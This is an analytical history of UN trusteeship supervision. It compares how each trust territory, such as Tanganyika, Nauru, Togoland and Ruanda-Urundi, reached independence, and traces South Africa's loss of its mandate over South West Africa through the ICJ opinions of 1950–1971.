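In the early 1950s the Assembly began asking the Council to report separately on each territory's progress towards self-government or independence. Belgium's delegate complained in 1954 that the Assembly was encroaching on the Council's work by demanding a full account of conditions in every territory. He argued that the Assembly didn't need one to judge whether the Council was doing its job.

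In December 1960 the Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which called for immediate steps to transfer power to the peoples of trust territories and other colonies. It stated that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. This reversed the approach of the League's Commission, which had spent years asking whether peoples were ready. From 1962 the Council told its missions to pay special attention to the resolution, and it forwarded petitions about Ruanda-Urundi to the Fourth Committee. A new Assembly committee on decolonisation also began reviewing the remaining trust territories.

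By 1976, New Guinea had become independent as part of Papua New Guinea, and the strategic territory of the Pacific Islands was the only trust territory left. That year the United States proposed that the Trusteeship Council stop reporting to the General Assembly, and the Council agreed by three votes to one, with the Soviet Union against. The Assembly's decolonisation committee continued to discuss the islands, but the United States refused to take part.

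### After the last trust territory

The Council suspended its work on 1 November 1994, a month after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent. It had already dropped its rule requiring annual meetings. In 2005 world leaders agreed that the UN should delete the Council from the Charter, but the Charter still provides for it. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page lists the Council's members as the five permanent members of the Security Council, who met in 2023 to elect a president and vice-president.

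The UN has since accepted much weaker supervision for Gaza. In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, the UN Security Council welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by US President Donald Trump, as a transitional administration and authorised it until 31 December 2027. This is a clearer end date than most trust territories had, though the Security Council can extend it. The Security Council asked the Board to report in writing every six months but provided for no petitions, hearings or visiting missions, and the United States can veto any attempt to add them. The Board delivered its first report in May 2026. In its second, in November, it complained that Israel had still not admitted the civil administration the Board had created to run Gaza (Lee and Amiri, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, 2026). Israel then agreed to let in an "initial pilot" of an international force (AsiaOne, *Board of Peace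 officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments*, 2026). On 4 December, more than a year after the resolution, the Board still did not govern Gaza, though its head said the force could enter within a month (AP, *International force could enter Gaza in a month*, 2026).

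## How the trust territories left trusteeship, 1956–1994

All eleven trust territories left trusteeship, eight of them between 1957 and 1962. Many ordinary colonies became independent in the same years, so we cannot judge supervision from the exit dates alone. We can learn more by comparing each territory with a neighbouring colony that the Trusteeship Council did not supervise. The United Nations' *Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories (1945-1999)* lists the exit years for both groups, though it wrongly dates Tanganyika's independence to 1963.

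| Trust territory (governing state) | Left trusteeship | Neighbouring colony (governing state) | Colony's independence | Trust territory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland (Britain) | March 1957, as part of Ghana | Gold Coast (Britain) | March 1957 | The same day |
| French Cameroun (France) | January 1960 | Gabon (France) | August 1960 | 7 months earlier |
| French Togoland (France) | April 1960 | Dahomey (France) | August 1960 | 3 months earlier |
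| Somaliland (Italy) | July 1960 | British Somaliland (Britain) | June 1960 | 5 days later |
| British Cameroons (Britain) | June and October 1961, joining Nigeria and Cameroon | Nigeria (Britain) | October 1960 | 8 to 12 months later |
| Tanganyika (Britain) | December 1961 | Uganda (Britain) | October 1962 | 10 months earlier |
| Western Samoa (New Zealand) | January 1962 | Fiji (Britain) | October 1970 | Almost 9 years earlier |
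| Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) | July 1962 | Belgian Congo (Belgium) | June 1960 | 2 years later |
| Nauru (Australia) | January 1968 | Gilbert Islands (Britain) | July 1979 | 11 years earlier |
| New Guinea (Australia) | September 1975 | Papua (Australia) | September 1975 | The same day |
| Pacific Islands (United States) | December 1990 and October 1994 | Guam (United States) | Still a US territory | Earlier |

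Six trust territories left before the colonies neighbouring them, two left on the same day, and three left later. In Africa the leads were ten months at most, and Ruanda-Urundi left two years after the Belgian Congo. The long leads were all in the Pacific, but Western Samoa and Nauru were governed by different states from the colonies beside them, so the gap may reflect a difference between New Zealand or Australia and Britain. New Zealand's own colony, the Cook Islands, became self-governing only three years after Samoa's independence.

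The comparison's one real strength is that nobody had chosen these territories, such as Tanganyika over Uganda, because they seemed readier for independence. Except for Somaliland, they had come under supervision because Germany or Japan lost a war.

Even so, eleven cases are too few to settle the cause. Several exits resulted from the same decision. According to the United Nations list, twelve ordinary French colonies in Africa became independent in 1960, the same year as French Cameroun and French Togoland. The gap also depends on which neighbour is compared. Tanganyika became independent ten months before Uganda but two years before Kenya, which had many more white settlers. A trust territory's exit could also speed up independence in the colony next door, which would shrink the gap and hide the effect of supervision. The individual cases are more informative than these comparisons.

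### Joining a neighbour

Britain had always run its two West African trust territories together with the colonies beside them. As the Gold Coast approached independence, Britain told the UN it could not keep governing British Togoland separately. In May 1956 the UN supervised a vote there, and 58% of voters chose union with the Gold Coast over continued trusteeship.

In the British Cameroons, the UN organised separate votes for the north and the south. Britain expected the north to vote in November 1959 to join Nigeria, but the voters chose to put off the decision. When they voted again in February 1961, they chose Nigeria, while the south chose Cameroon. Neither ballot offered separate independence, though some southerners wanted it. The UN had a good deal of influence over which country each territory joined, but it did not have to push Britain to leave.

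### Somaliland's ten years

Britain captured Italian Somaliland in 1941 and ran it for the rest of the decade. The main nationalist party, the Somali Youth League, opposed Italy's return, but in November 1949 the General Assembly placed the territory under Italian trusteeship for ten years. The Assembly also placed an advisory council of delegates from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines in Mogadishu, the capital, so supervisors lived in the territory throughout the trusteeship. An assassin killed the Egyptian delegate in 1957.

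Italy left Somaliland on 1 July 1960, five months before the deadline. The deadline was probably easy to keep because Italy had accepted it before getting the territory. Neither Italy nor the Assembly had to prove each year whether Somalis were ready, and everyone could plan around the date. Still, this was not a forced exit, since Italy did not resist leaving and had governed Somaliland only because the UN offered it the territory.

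The date set for the independence of Italian-administered Somaliland also led Britain to bring forward independence for British Somaliland, an ordinary colony, so that the two could unite. They did so on 1 July 1960, after British Somaliland had been a separate state for five days. British ministers then found it harder to explain why Tanganyika should wait.

### The timetable for Tanganyika

According to an account published by South African History Online, Tanganyika in the early 1950s was about as apolitical as any country could be. In 1954 a four-member visiting mission toured the territory. The members from El Salvador, India and the United States recommended a timetable for self-government within 20 to 25 years, but the chairman, a New Zealander, dissented.

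In March 1955 the British Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the House of Commons that a timetable was "wholly unacceptable" (Hansard, 1955). He said Britain had to give the mission every facility to inquire, but the government alone would decide which recommendations to carry out. He also complained that the mission had listened too much to the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), a nationalist party that Julius Nyerere had helped to found the year before.

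The two sides had argued about timetables in the Trusteeship Council a few weeks earlier. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of the Cameroons* (1955), which also covers Tanganyika, records the exchange. Grattan-Bellew, Britain's representative for Tanganyika, argued that missing a date would frustrate people and that setting a distant one to be safe would discourage them. He thought a date would be very hard to change once announced. India's delegate, Jaipal, who had been on the mission, pointed out that the mission's report allowed for revisions. He thought a timetable would make violence less likely because it would give nationalists something definite to work towards.

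Grattan-Bellew also said that people in Tanganyika knew from experience that the territory would not be ready in 20 to 25 years. He described the neighbouring countries as far more advanced, politically and economically. Tanganyika became independent less than seven years later, before Uganda and Kenya.

The American member of the mission, Mason Sears, got no support from his own government. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)* (1955) reports that Britain and Belgium had complained to Washington about the mission's recommendations. The State Department then instructed Sears to tell the Council that the United States considered a timetable unrealistic. Officials in Washington also worried that timetables for Africa would lead to demands for one in America's Pacific islands. The Council did not endorse the timetable, as Lennox-Boyd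 told the Commons in May (Hansard), so it had not formally called on Britain to set a date.

TANU gained more from the affair than the Council's decision suggests. Nyerere spoke to the Council in March 1955 and asked it to declare that Tanganyika would be a mainly African country. Grattan-Bellew had just called that question premature, although Africans made up more than 90% of the population. Over the next few years TANU built a mass membership and dominated the elections of 1958 and 1959.

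In early 1959, British officials were still thinking of independence for Tanganyika around 1970. In May 1960 a new Colonial Secretary, Iain Macleod, sped up the plan sharply. In March 1961 he and Nyerere's government took only three days to agree on everything, including independence that December. In his closing speech, reproduced in the Colonial Office's *Tanganyika Constitutional Conference* (1961), Macleod admitted that some might find the progress "rapid beyond reasonable expectations". Britain also promised to propose to the UN that the trusteeship end.

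In *Voices from Tanganyika*, Lohrmann (2008) finds that trust status was a decisive factor in the timing of Tanganyika's independence, and stresses how Tanganyikans used petitions and UN visiting missions for their own ends. In *Government Publications relating to Tanganyika, 1919-1961*, Read (1979) considers the effect of supervision on British policy debatable, because Britain administered Tanganyika much as it did Uganda and Kenya. These views are compatible, since supervision could help a party to organise without changing how officials ran the districts.

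Britain had other reasons to hurry. In July 1959 the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, circulated a study to the cabinet, since published as *How the British govt viewed the future of Africa in 1959*. It described a general African wish to end European rule, and warned that Pan-African conferences were making politicians more impatient and that the Soviet Union was backing them. Uganda faced the same pressures, but it also had a long dispute over the status of the kingdom of Buganda, while Tanganyika had one dominant party and a leader whom Britain trusted. That difference may explain much of the ten-month gap. Supervision probably brought Tanganyika's independence forward somewhat, but by 1961 Britain was no longer trying to stay.

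### Two French territories and two elections

France fought hardest against the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC) and later refused to discuss the party's petitions. The UPC's leader, Ruben Um Nyobé, first spoke at the UN in 1952. He and other petitioners from French Cameroun returned in 1954 to raise the reunification of the two Cameroons, political liberties and the territory's ties to France. In February 1955 the UN Trusteeship Council voted 11 to none to take note of their general questions. Haiti wanted the next visiting mission to investigate these questions, but the Council put off deciding whether it should.

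Riots broke out that May, and France banned the UPC in July. Part of the party took up arms at the end of 1956. French forces moved villagers into guarded settlements to cut the fighters off from food and information, and in September 1958 a French patrol killed Um Nyobé. His party had sent the UN more petitions than most territories ever did, but the petitions did not get the ban lifted or stop the war.

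France then agreed to the independence that the UPC had demanded, but with the UPC's opponents in charge. Ahmadou Ahidjo's government came from a 1956 election, held while the UPC was illegal. Several African states at the UN wanted a new election before independence. A visiting mission saw no need for one, and in March 1959 the Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship in January 1960 without a new election. After independence, French officers kept helping Ahidjo's army fight the UPC. In 2025 French president Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that France had waged a war in Cameroon before and after 1960.

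The Assembly treated French Togoland differently. In October 1956 France held a referendum there on a new constitution, which gave the territory some self-government within the French Union, the body linking France and its dependencies. The only alternative on the ballot was to remain under trusteeship. About 93% of those who voted approved the constitution, and France asked the UN to end its supervision.

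The Assembly refused and did not recognise the vote, which France had run alone and which had not offered independence. The Assembly wanted a new parliament elected by universal suffrage under UN supervision, and France eventually accepted. Sylvanus Olympio's party, which wanted full independence, won that election in April 1958 and took office.

The Assembly could not order France out of either territory, but France needed its agreement to end supervision respectably. In Togoland the Assembly used that power to insist on an election, which the French side lost. In Cameroun it agreed without asking for an election, and France's allies stayed in government.

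### Belgian troops in Ruanda-Urundi

Ruanda-Urundi consisted of two kingdoms, today's Rwanda and Burundi. In Rwanda, Belgium had long governed through the Tutsi minority but switched its support to the Hutu majority when violence broke out in 1959. Thousands of Tutsi fled. Belgium planned elections for January 1961. In *Question of the future of Ruanda-Urundi* (1960), the UN General Assembly, which supervised Belgium's trusteeship, recommended postponing them so that refugees could come home, prisoners could go free and UN officials could supervise the vote.

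Belgium agreed to wait, but that same January Hutu leaders met at Gitarama, deposed Rwanda's absent king and declared a republic. Latham-Koenig (1962), in *Another Congo?*, wrote that the Belgians had to accept a fait accompli. According to the UN General Assembly record of June 1962, Thaddée Siryuyumunsi, the president of Burundi's legislature, told the Assembly's Fourth Committee that the coup was a colonial intrigue and that Belgium had broken its promises by recognising the new government. Latham-Koenig is too kind to Belgium, because the senior Belgian official in Rwanda, Guy Logiest, had openly favoured the Hutu parties. The UN supervised elections in September 1961, and the Hutu party won easily in Rwanda.

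The UN General Assembly's resolution *Question of the future of Ruanda-Urundi* (1962), adopted in February, envisaged independence on 1 July that year. It also called for Belgian forces to leave before then, except for any that a UN commission, after consulting Belgium and the local authorities, thought temporarily necessary.

By June most of the Belgian troops were still there. They numbered only about 1,200, but they became the main subject of the debate. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, accepted 1 July as the date of independence. According to another UN General Assembly record, he wanted the troops to stay for about three more months, at the disposal of the two new governments. He listed eighteen violent incidents in Rwanda since February, mostly attacks from outside, and quoted the UN commission's finding that the local forces could not yet replace the Belgians. He promised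 to withdraw the troops if the two governments and the UN insisted.

Romania's delegate accused Spaak of changing position. He said that in February Spaak had called withdrawal before independence the ideal solution and had accepted the wording of the resolution. In his view, Belgium had agreed because it expected to reach a deal with the two governments to keep its troops there, and needed a new argument when that failed. A deal was difficult because, according to the same UN General Assembly record, Burundi would not celebrate independence until every Belgian soldier had left, while Rwanda now wanted to decide for itself after 1 July.

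On 27 June, the Assembly adopted Resolution 1746, printed in the UN General Assembly's *The future of Ruanda-Urundi* (1962). The resolution ended the trusteeship on 1 July "in agreement with the Administering Authority". Belgian troops would have no further role from that day and had to leave by 1 August, under the supervision of UN experts.

Belgium therefore gave up its three months, and the Assembly dropped its demand that the troops leave before independence. The resolution also respected the new states' sovereign rights, which left either free to invite troops back. Latham-Koenig reported that Rwanda intended to do so. The Belgian troops left that summer.

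Spaak's concern about order may have been partly an excuse, but it had some basis. In December 1963 Tutsi exiles attacked Rwanda from Burundi, and officials and militias in Rwanda killed about 10,000 Tutsi in response. Belgian soldiers probably would not have prevented the killings, since they had been there during the violence of 1959 to 1961. The Assembly forced Belgium to make a concession about troops, but it did not force Belgium to leave the territory. Belgium had little reason to stay, because it had lost the Congo in 1960 amid mutiny and foreign intervention and was covering a deficit of 300 million francs in Ruanda-Urundi's budgets.

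### Samoa, New Guinea and Nauru

New Zealand, which had suppressed the Mau in the 1920s, worked with Samoan leaders after the Second World War to prepare for independence. In 1947 it invited a UN mission to look into a Samoan petition for self-government. Only chiefs could vote in most parliamentary elections, but the UN insisted that every adult have a vote on independence in May 1961, and a large majority approved it.

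Australia was slower in New Guinea. In 1962 a visiting mission under the British diplomat Hugh Foot urged it to set up a parliament of about 100 members, and in 1964 Australia held elections for one with 64. The territory became independent only after the Australian Labor Party, which had promised to leave quickly, won the election of 1972. Many people in the New Guinea highlands thought independence was coming too fast. Australia governed New Guinea together with Papua, a colony outside UN supervision, so both became independent on the same day. The UN may have hastened independence for both, but the change of government in Canberra seems to have mattered more.

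Nauru differed because the Nauruans and the UN named a date for independence that Australia did not want to accept. Australia governed the island on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, whose farmers got cheap fertiliser from its phosphate. Mining was destroying the land, and in the early 1960s Australia offered to move the 3,000 or so Nauruans to Curtis Island, off Queensland, where they would have become Australian citizens with some local self-government. The Nauruans turned the offer down in 1964 because they wanted to remain a separate people with their own government.

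The Nauruans' head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, asked for independence by 31 January 1968, the anniversary of the return of Nauruans whom Japan had deported during the Second World War. Australia would not commit to a date. In December 1965 the General Assembly called for independence by that date, and it repeated the demand a year later.

By the 1967 talks, Australia had accepted that the Nauruans would run their own affairs, but it wanted to keep control of defence and foreign relations. DeRoburt said Nauru could discuss a treaty after independence, but not as a condition of it. In October Australia gave way, and Nauru became fully independent on the day DeRoburt had chosen. The three governments had already agreed to sell the phosphate business to the Nauruans, who took it over in 1970.

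### The United States leaves on its own terms

The United States had more control over its exit from trusteeship than any other governing state, because it could veto a Security Council decision to end the trusteeship over the Pacific Islands. The Soviet Union could also veto such a decision.

In 1961 a visiting mission criticised American neglect of the islands' schools, hospitals and roads. The Kennedy administration responded by spending much more there, which improved services. The criticism also gave Washington another reason to secure its hold on the islands. The administration began planning to bring them into a permanent relationship with the United States, partly by making American rule more attractive before the islanders voted on their future.

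The Northern Mariana Islands wanted closer ties with the United States than the other districts did. According to the United Nations study of Article 83, their legislature told the Trusteeship Council in the early 1970s that the islands would secede from the trust territory "by force of arms if necessary", with or without UN approval. In June 1975, with a UN mission observing, almost 79% of voters approved a commonwealth under American sovereignty. The United Nations has since written that every trust territory became independent or voluntarily joined a neighbouring state, though "neighbouring" describes the United States only loosely in this case.

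The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia chose "free association", under which they would govern themselves and receive American money, while the United States remained responsible for their defence and could keep other countries' forces out. The United States also kept its missile range at Kwajalein, in the Marshalls. In 1986 the Trusteeship Council, where the Soviet Union was the only critic, found that the United States had met its obligations. That November the United States declared the trusteeship over for these two states and the northern Marianas.

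The United States had not asked the Security Council to approve the new arrangements for the islands because it expected a Soviet veto. They took effect anyway, and the Council approved them only in December 1990, after US-Soviet relations had improved. Cuba cast the only vote against. The expected veto had delayed the legal end of supervision by four years but had not changed who governed the islands.

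Palau took longer because of its own voters. Its constitution, which came into force in 1981, banned nuclear weapons from its territory unless 75% of voters agreed to admit them. The United States wanted its warships to be able to visit without disclosing whether they carried any, so free association needed 75% approval. Palau voted on it seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time a majority approved, but never 75%. Palauans lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 1992, and 68% voted yes the next year. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the United States kept its military rights there for fifty years.

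For more than a decade, a few thousand voters in Palau used a constitutional rule to hold up an agreement that the United States wanted. They obstructed the United States more effectively than the Trusteeship Council ever had. But the rule also kept Palau under trusteeship, and the United States eventually got the agreement it had asked for.

### The strongest candidates

No stronger party supplied the force in any of these exits, so the table applies only the other four conditions for a forced exit.

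| Territory | Guardian wanted to stay and could have | Supervisor called for it to go | It gave up real control | It would have stayed longer without the supervisor's pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | No | No, it supervised the vote | Yes | No |
| French Cameroun | Yes, until 1958 | Only after France had agreed | Partly | Perhaps by some months |
| French Togoland | Yes, until 1958 | Not directly, it demanded an election | Mostly | Perhaps by some months |
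| Somaliland | No, Italy had accepted the limit | Yes, in advance | Yes | Probably |
| British Cameroons | No | Yes, with British agreement | Yes | No |
| Tanganyika | Yes, until 1960 | Not with a date before Britain chose one | Yes | Perhaps |
| Western Samoa | No | Yes, with New Zealand's agreement | Yes | Perhaps |
| Ruanda-Urundi | No, apart from the troops | Yes | Yes | By a few months at most |
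| Nauru | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| New Guinea | Yes, until 1972 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Pacific Islands | Yes, as a military power | No, it accepted American terms | Partly | No |

French Togoland and Nauru are the strongest candidates for cases where supervision changed the outcome. In Togoland, the UN General Assembly blocked a settlement that would have kept the territory inside the French Union, and the election it demanded removed the government France preferred. In the autumn of 1958, France agreed that both Togoland and Cameroun would become independent in 1960, about a year before it accepted independence for its other African colonies. This one-year lead may be the clearest effect of supervision on French policy.

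But France was also fighting a war in Algeria, and a 1956 law had given all its African colonies elected governments with limited powers. Ghana, independent since 1957, bordered Togoland and wanted to absorb it. Dahomey, which had neither a trusteeship nor a UN-supervised election, became independent three months after Togoland. The Assembly probably had more effect on who led Togoland at independence than on the date.

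The case that UN support hastened independence is stronger for Nauru. Australia had its own plan for the island and resisted full independence until three months before it happened. The General Assembly named a date, and Nauru became independent on that date. Australia kept Papua until 1975 and Britain kept the Gilbert Islands until 1979, so without UN support Nauru's 3,000 people might well have waited years longer.

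Australia also had reasons other than UN pressure to give way. The Nauruans had refused to move and negotiated very well, and Australia's partners, Britain and New Zealand, had less interest than it did in controlling the island's foreign policy. Australia also had to defend its record in New Guinea before the same Assembly, which made a quarrel over a tiny island more damaging. Conceding was easier because the phosphate agreement ensured that Australian farmers would go on getting supplies, though at a higher price. Nauru comes close to being a case where the supervisor alone forced an exit, but Australia was resisting only the last part of independence and lost little by conceding it.

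## South Africa's refusal of supervision and the loss of its legal title, 1946–1971

After Britain left Palestine in May 1948, South West Africa was the only mandate left. South Africa had refused to place it under trusteeship, and soon argued that nobody had inherited the League's right to supervise it. The UN and the International Court of Justice spent the next two decades rejecting that argument, and eventually declared that South Africa had lost the right to govern the territory.

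### The request to annex

In January 1946 South Africa told the UN General Assembly that it would consult the territory's inhabitants, both European and African, about their future and submit the outcome to the Assembly "for judgment". In April it told the League's final Assembly that it wanted other states to recognise the territory as part of South Africa. Until then, it said, the end of the League would not diminish its duties under the mandate.

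Smuts, prime minister again, brought the request to New York that autumn. He reported that most of the Africans his officials had consulted wanted to join South Africa. In December the Assembly refused, reasoning that the African inhabitants were not yet politically developed enough to give a considered opinion. It thus stopped the guardian from annexing the territory with reasoning similar to what the League's Commission had often used to keep a people under its guardian.

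Smuts did not think the legal label mattered much. "The facts are quite clear: we have the power," he said that year, in a speech quoted in Saunders (1990), *South African Strategy and Namibian Decolonisation*. The British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice later made a similar point, writing that South Africa could simply have incorporated the territory in 1945 or 1946 and that only war could have reversed this (Fitzmaurice 1971, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*). It instead asked permission, which left the territory with its separate international status and gave South Africa's opponents evidence that even Smuts had thought the Assembly entitled to decide.

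South Africa dropped the plan in 1947 but still would not propose a trusteeship agreement. It sent the UN one report on the territory. The National Party, which had defeated Smuts in 1948, then gave the territory's white voters six seats in the South African parliament. In July 1949 the new government told the UN that it no longer saw "any real benefit" in reporting and would stop, according to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971).

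### Could the mandate outlive the League?

The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a formal legal answer that is not binding by itself. South Africa argued that the mandate had ended with the League, much as an agent's authority ends when the person who gave it dies. In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the Court thought this argument relied too much on the word "mandate", since the League had not hired South Africa as an agent. States had created the mandate for the good of the inhabitants and of humanity, and that purpose outlasted the League.

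The judges added that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, as South Africa argued, that authority had lapsed too, so South Africa could not keep its rights under the mandate while denying its duties.

The transfer of supervision to the UN was harder to show, because no document expressly provided for it. The Court relied on Article 80 of the UN Charter, which preserved the existing rights of "any peoples" until a trusteeship agreement replaced them. It reasoned that the inhabitants' rights would mean little without a supervisor, and that the Assembly could fill that role because the Charter let it discuss and make recommendations on anything within the UN's scope. The judges concluded by twelve votes to two that South Africa had to send the Assembly annual reports and petitions. They held unanimously that South Africa could not change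 the territory's status without UN consent, and cited Smuts's request as an admission of this.

The Court sided with South Africa on one point, finding by eight votes to six that the country had no duty to accept trusteeship. The Charter provided for trusteeship by agreement, and an agreement needs consent. The Court also limited the Assembly's supervision, which should be no stricter than the League's and should follow the League's procedure as far as possible.

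A UN committee then offered South Africa almost exactly the old arrangement, including a new body of experts to replace the Permanent Mandates Commission. South Africa refused to account to the UN in any form, and further talks between 1952 and 1959 also failed.

### Votes and hearings, 1955–1956

The League's Council had needed unanimity, while the UN General Assembly decided important questions by a two-thirds majority and so could criticise South Africa more easily. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether this rule exceeded the limit the Court had set on supervision. In *Voting Procedure on Questions relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955), the Court approved the two-thirds rule. It held that the limit applied to the substance of supervision, and that the Assembly could not adopt another body's voting system without amending the Charter.

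Two of the judges, Helge Klaestad and Hersch Lauterpacht, reached the same result for a different reason. They pointed out that the Assembly's resolutions on the territory were only recommendations, which South Africa did not have to obey unless it had voted for them. South Africa was therefore no worse off than under the League. This reasoning was sensible in 1955, but it became awkward for the Court once the Assembly claimed to do more than recommend.

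In *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), the International Court of Justice considered whether the Assembly's committee could hear petitioners in person. The League had never done so, and the mandatory powers had fought hard to prevent it. A majority of the Court allowed hearings for people who had already petitioned in writing, provided the Assembly thought them necessary for effective supervision. The judges did not consider this an increase in supervision, because the League's Council could have authorised hearings. By then the committee was working without South Africa's reports or co-operation, and petitioners were among its few sources.

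South Africa accepted none of the three opinions. Saunders puts the number of Assembly resolutions against it between 1950 and 1965 at 73.

### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

Unlike an advisory opinion, a judgment in a case between states is binding. The judges had held in 1950 that the mandate's court clause was still in force, and in November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, used it to sue South Africa. They complained of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial separation and white rule, and of the country's refusal to report and its military activity in the territory.

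In December 1962 the Court decided, by eight votes to seven, that it could hear the case. Arguments and testimony lasted from March to November 1965, according to the International Court of Justice's overview of *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*. In July 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the Court's Australian president, Percy Spender, used a casting vote to dismiss the claims. The Court did not decide whether apartheid violated the mandate, or even whether the mandate still existed.

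The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966) explains that the majority divided the mandate's provisions into two kinds. Some gave individual League members rights of their own, such as the right of their missionaries to work in the territory. Others governed how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and South Africa owed those duties to the League as a whole. On this reasoning, Ethiopia and Liberia could have sued over their missionaries but had no legal interest in the treatment of the inhabitants. The majority saw no conflict with the 1962 decision. It held that a clause letting states come to court did not itself give them the rights they claimed there, or entitle them to complain about every part of the mandate.

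The two states had argued that somebody must be able to enforce the trust, because a mandatory power could otherwise ignore it. The majority answered that a right does not exist merely because it would be useful, and that unenforceable duties were common in international law. It also thought the League had relied on persuasion rather than lawsuits. That was a fair description of the League, but persuasion requires a guardian that will at least talk to its supervisor, and South Africa had stopped reporting seventeen years before the judgment.

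Many African and Asian governments were furious about the judgment. At a meeting of the Asian-African legal body now called AALCO, Pakistan's delegate said his government and people were "thoroughly disappointed", but admitted he had not read the full judgment.

### The UN ends the mandate

Three months later, on 27 October 1966, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2145 by 114 votes to two. The resolution declared that South Africa had failed in its duties and had in fact "disavowed" the mandate. It therefore declared the mandate terminated and placed the territory under the UN's direct responsibility. In 1967 the Assembly created a council to run the territory until independence, which it hoped would come by June 1968, but South Africa never let the council in.

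The Assembly turned to the Security Council, whose decisions can bind states. In 1969 the Council told South Africa to leave Namibia, as the UN now called the territory, by 4 October. South Africa ignored the deadline. On 30 January 1970, in Resolution 276, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal, along with everything it had done on Namibia's behalf since the mandate ended. The resolution also called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that conflicted with this declaration. That July the Council asked the Court what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for other states.

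### The argument for revocation

Only four of the judges who were on the Court when it dismissed the earlier case in 1966 were still members when it answered. South Africa objected to three of the fifteen judges because they had dealt with the territory as diplomats at the UN, and it asked to appoint a judge of its own, as it had in the earlier case. The Court rejected the objections and the request, and five of its members criticised some of these decisions, according to a summary by the International Court of Justice.

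On 21 June 1971 the Court held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. The Security Council had not asked whether the mandate had validly ended, but South Africa and France disputed this, so the judges examined it anyway. Their argument had six steps:

1. South Africa's right to govern the territory came only from the mandate.
2. The mandate was an international agreement that attached duties to that right, including a duty to accept supervision.
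3. A party that disowns its duties under such an agreement, or does not carry them out, cannot keep the rights that depend on them.
4. International law presumes that a serious breach entitles the other side to end an agreement, even if the text never mentions this.
5. South Africa had committed such a breach by repudiating the mandate and violating provisions essential to its purpose.
6. The UN had taken over the League's supervision, so it could declare the breach and end the mandate without the wrongdoer's consent.

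The Court took its test for a serious breach from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. South Africa countered by claiming other titles to the territory, based on its conquest of 1915, its long occupation, and what it said were the inhabitants' wishes. It also told the judges that no law prevented it from annexing the territory. The Court replied that such claims could not apply to a mandated territory, since the founders of the mandate system had meant to rule out annexation.

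### Had anyone agreed that a mandate could be revoked?

South Africa's main objection was that the League had never had the power to revoke a mandate, so the UN could not have inherited it. Woodrow Wilson's draft of the Covenant would have let inhabitants ask the League to replace a mandatory power, but the final text left this out. The judges thought Wilson had assumed that mandates were revocable and had proposed these requests as a special procedure. They also quoted Smuts's plan of 1918, under which the League could take a mandate away after "flagrant and prolonged abuse". Smuts had not meant the plan for South West Africa, but the Court held that the principle was the same.

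Fitzmaurice, one of the two dissenters, argued that the powers had accepted mandates only because they expected secure tenure, and that no state would have let others evict it unless the text explicitly allowed it. There is considerable historical support for his argument. In January 1919 the British and French ministers at Paris objected that nobody would develop a territory they might lose. Fitzmaurice also compared South Africa to the King of Ruritania, who might break his country's international obligations without ceasing to be king.

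The comparison is imperfect because South Africa had governed the territory on the League's behalf, whereas a king of Ruritania does not hold his throne under an international agreement. Fitzmaurice had a stronger argument from contract law. If the Court treated the mandate as a contract that a breach could end, it should also have applied the rule that no one can make a party to a contract accept a new partner. One of South Africa's supposed breaches was its refusal to accept the UN as a new partner.

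Fitzmaurice also disagreed with the Court about how to read an old treaty. He asked what governments had intended in 1919, while the majority held that ideas such as the "sacred trust" were meant to develop, and that fifty years of decolonisation had made independence the goal of the trust. Fitzmaurice was probably right about what the mandatory powers thought they were signing. But a guardian that nobody may ever dismiss is hard to tell apart from an owner, so the Court's reading makes better sense of a trust.

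South Africa also relied on the League's unanimity rule, which would have let it veto the revocation of its own mandate. The Court answered that requiring a wrongdoer's consent would make revocation impossible. Its president, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, pointed out that South Africa's own lawyers had conceded that the League could have expelled South Africa and then revoked the mandate without its vote. Fitzmaurice thought this concession helped South Africa, because the League would hardly have needed to expel it first if it could revoke a mandate directly.

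### Judge in its own cause

Other objections concerned the Assembly. South Africa said that the Assembly was a political body and had no business deciding that somebody had broken the law. Fitzmaurice added that it had acted as both accuser and judge, without giving the accused the usual safeguards. The Court replied that a supervisor's job is to judge the guardian's conduct. It also used its 1966 judgment to argue against South Africa. If disputes about the inhabitants' treatment belonged with political bodies and not with the Court, those bodies had to be able to act on them, or there would be no remedy.

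That answer is reasonable but incomplete. Fitzmaurice pointed out that the Assembly could have asked the Court in 1967 whether South Africa had breached the mandate. Instead, the Assembly had declared the breach first, and the Security Council asked for the Court's opinion four years later.

It was also unclear how the Assembly could terminate the mandate, since the Charter generally allowed it only to make recommendations. The Court held that the Assembly could still make decisions with legal effect in particular cases within its competence. Fitzmaurice complained that the majority had ignored the reasoning of 1955, when the Assembly's power seemed acceptable largely because the Assembly could not bind South Africa. He also pointed out that if the UN governed the territory itself, it would have to report to itself.

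The last objection was that the Court refused to hear evidence. South Africa offered to show that apartheid benefited the inhabitants, and proposed a vote in the territory, supervised jointly by itself and the Court, on whether South African rule should continue. The judges refused both offers. They held that South Africa's published laws restricted people purely because of race, which violated the Charter regardless of the government's intentions or any effects it could prove. Fitzmaurice thought the Court should at least have heard South Africa's evidence.

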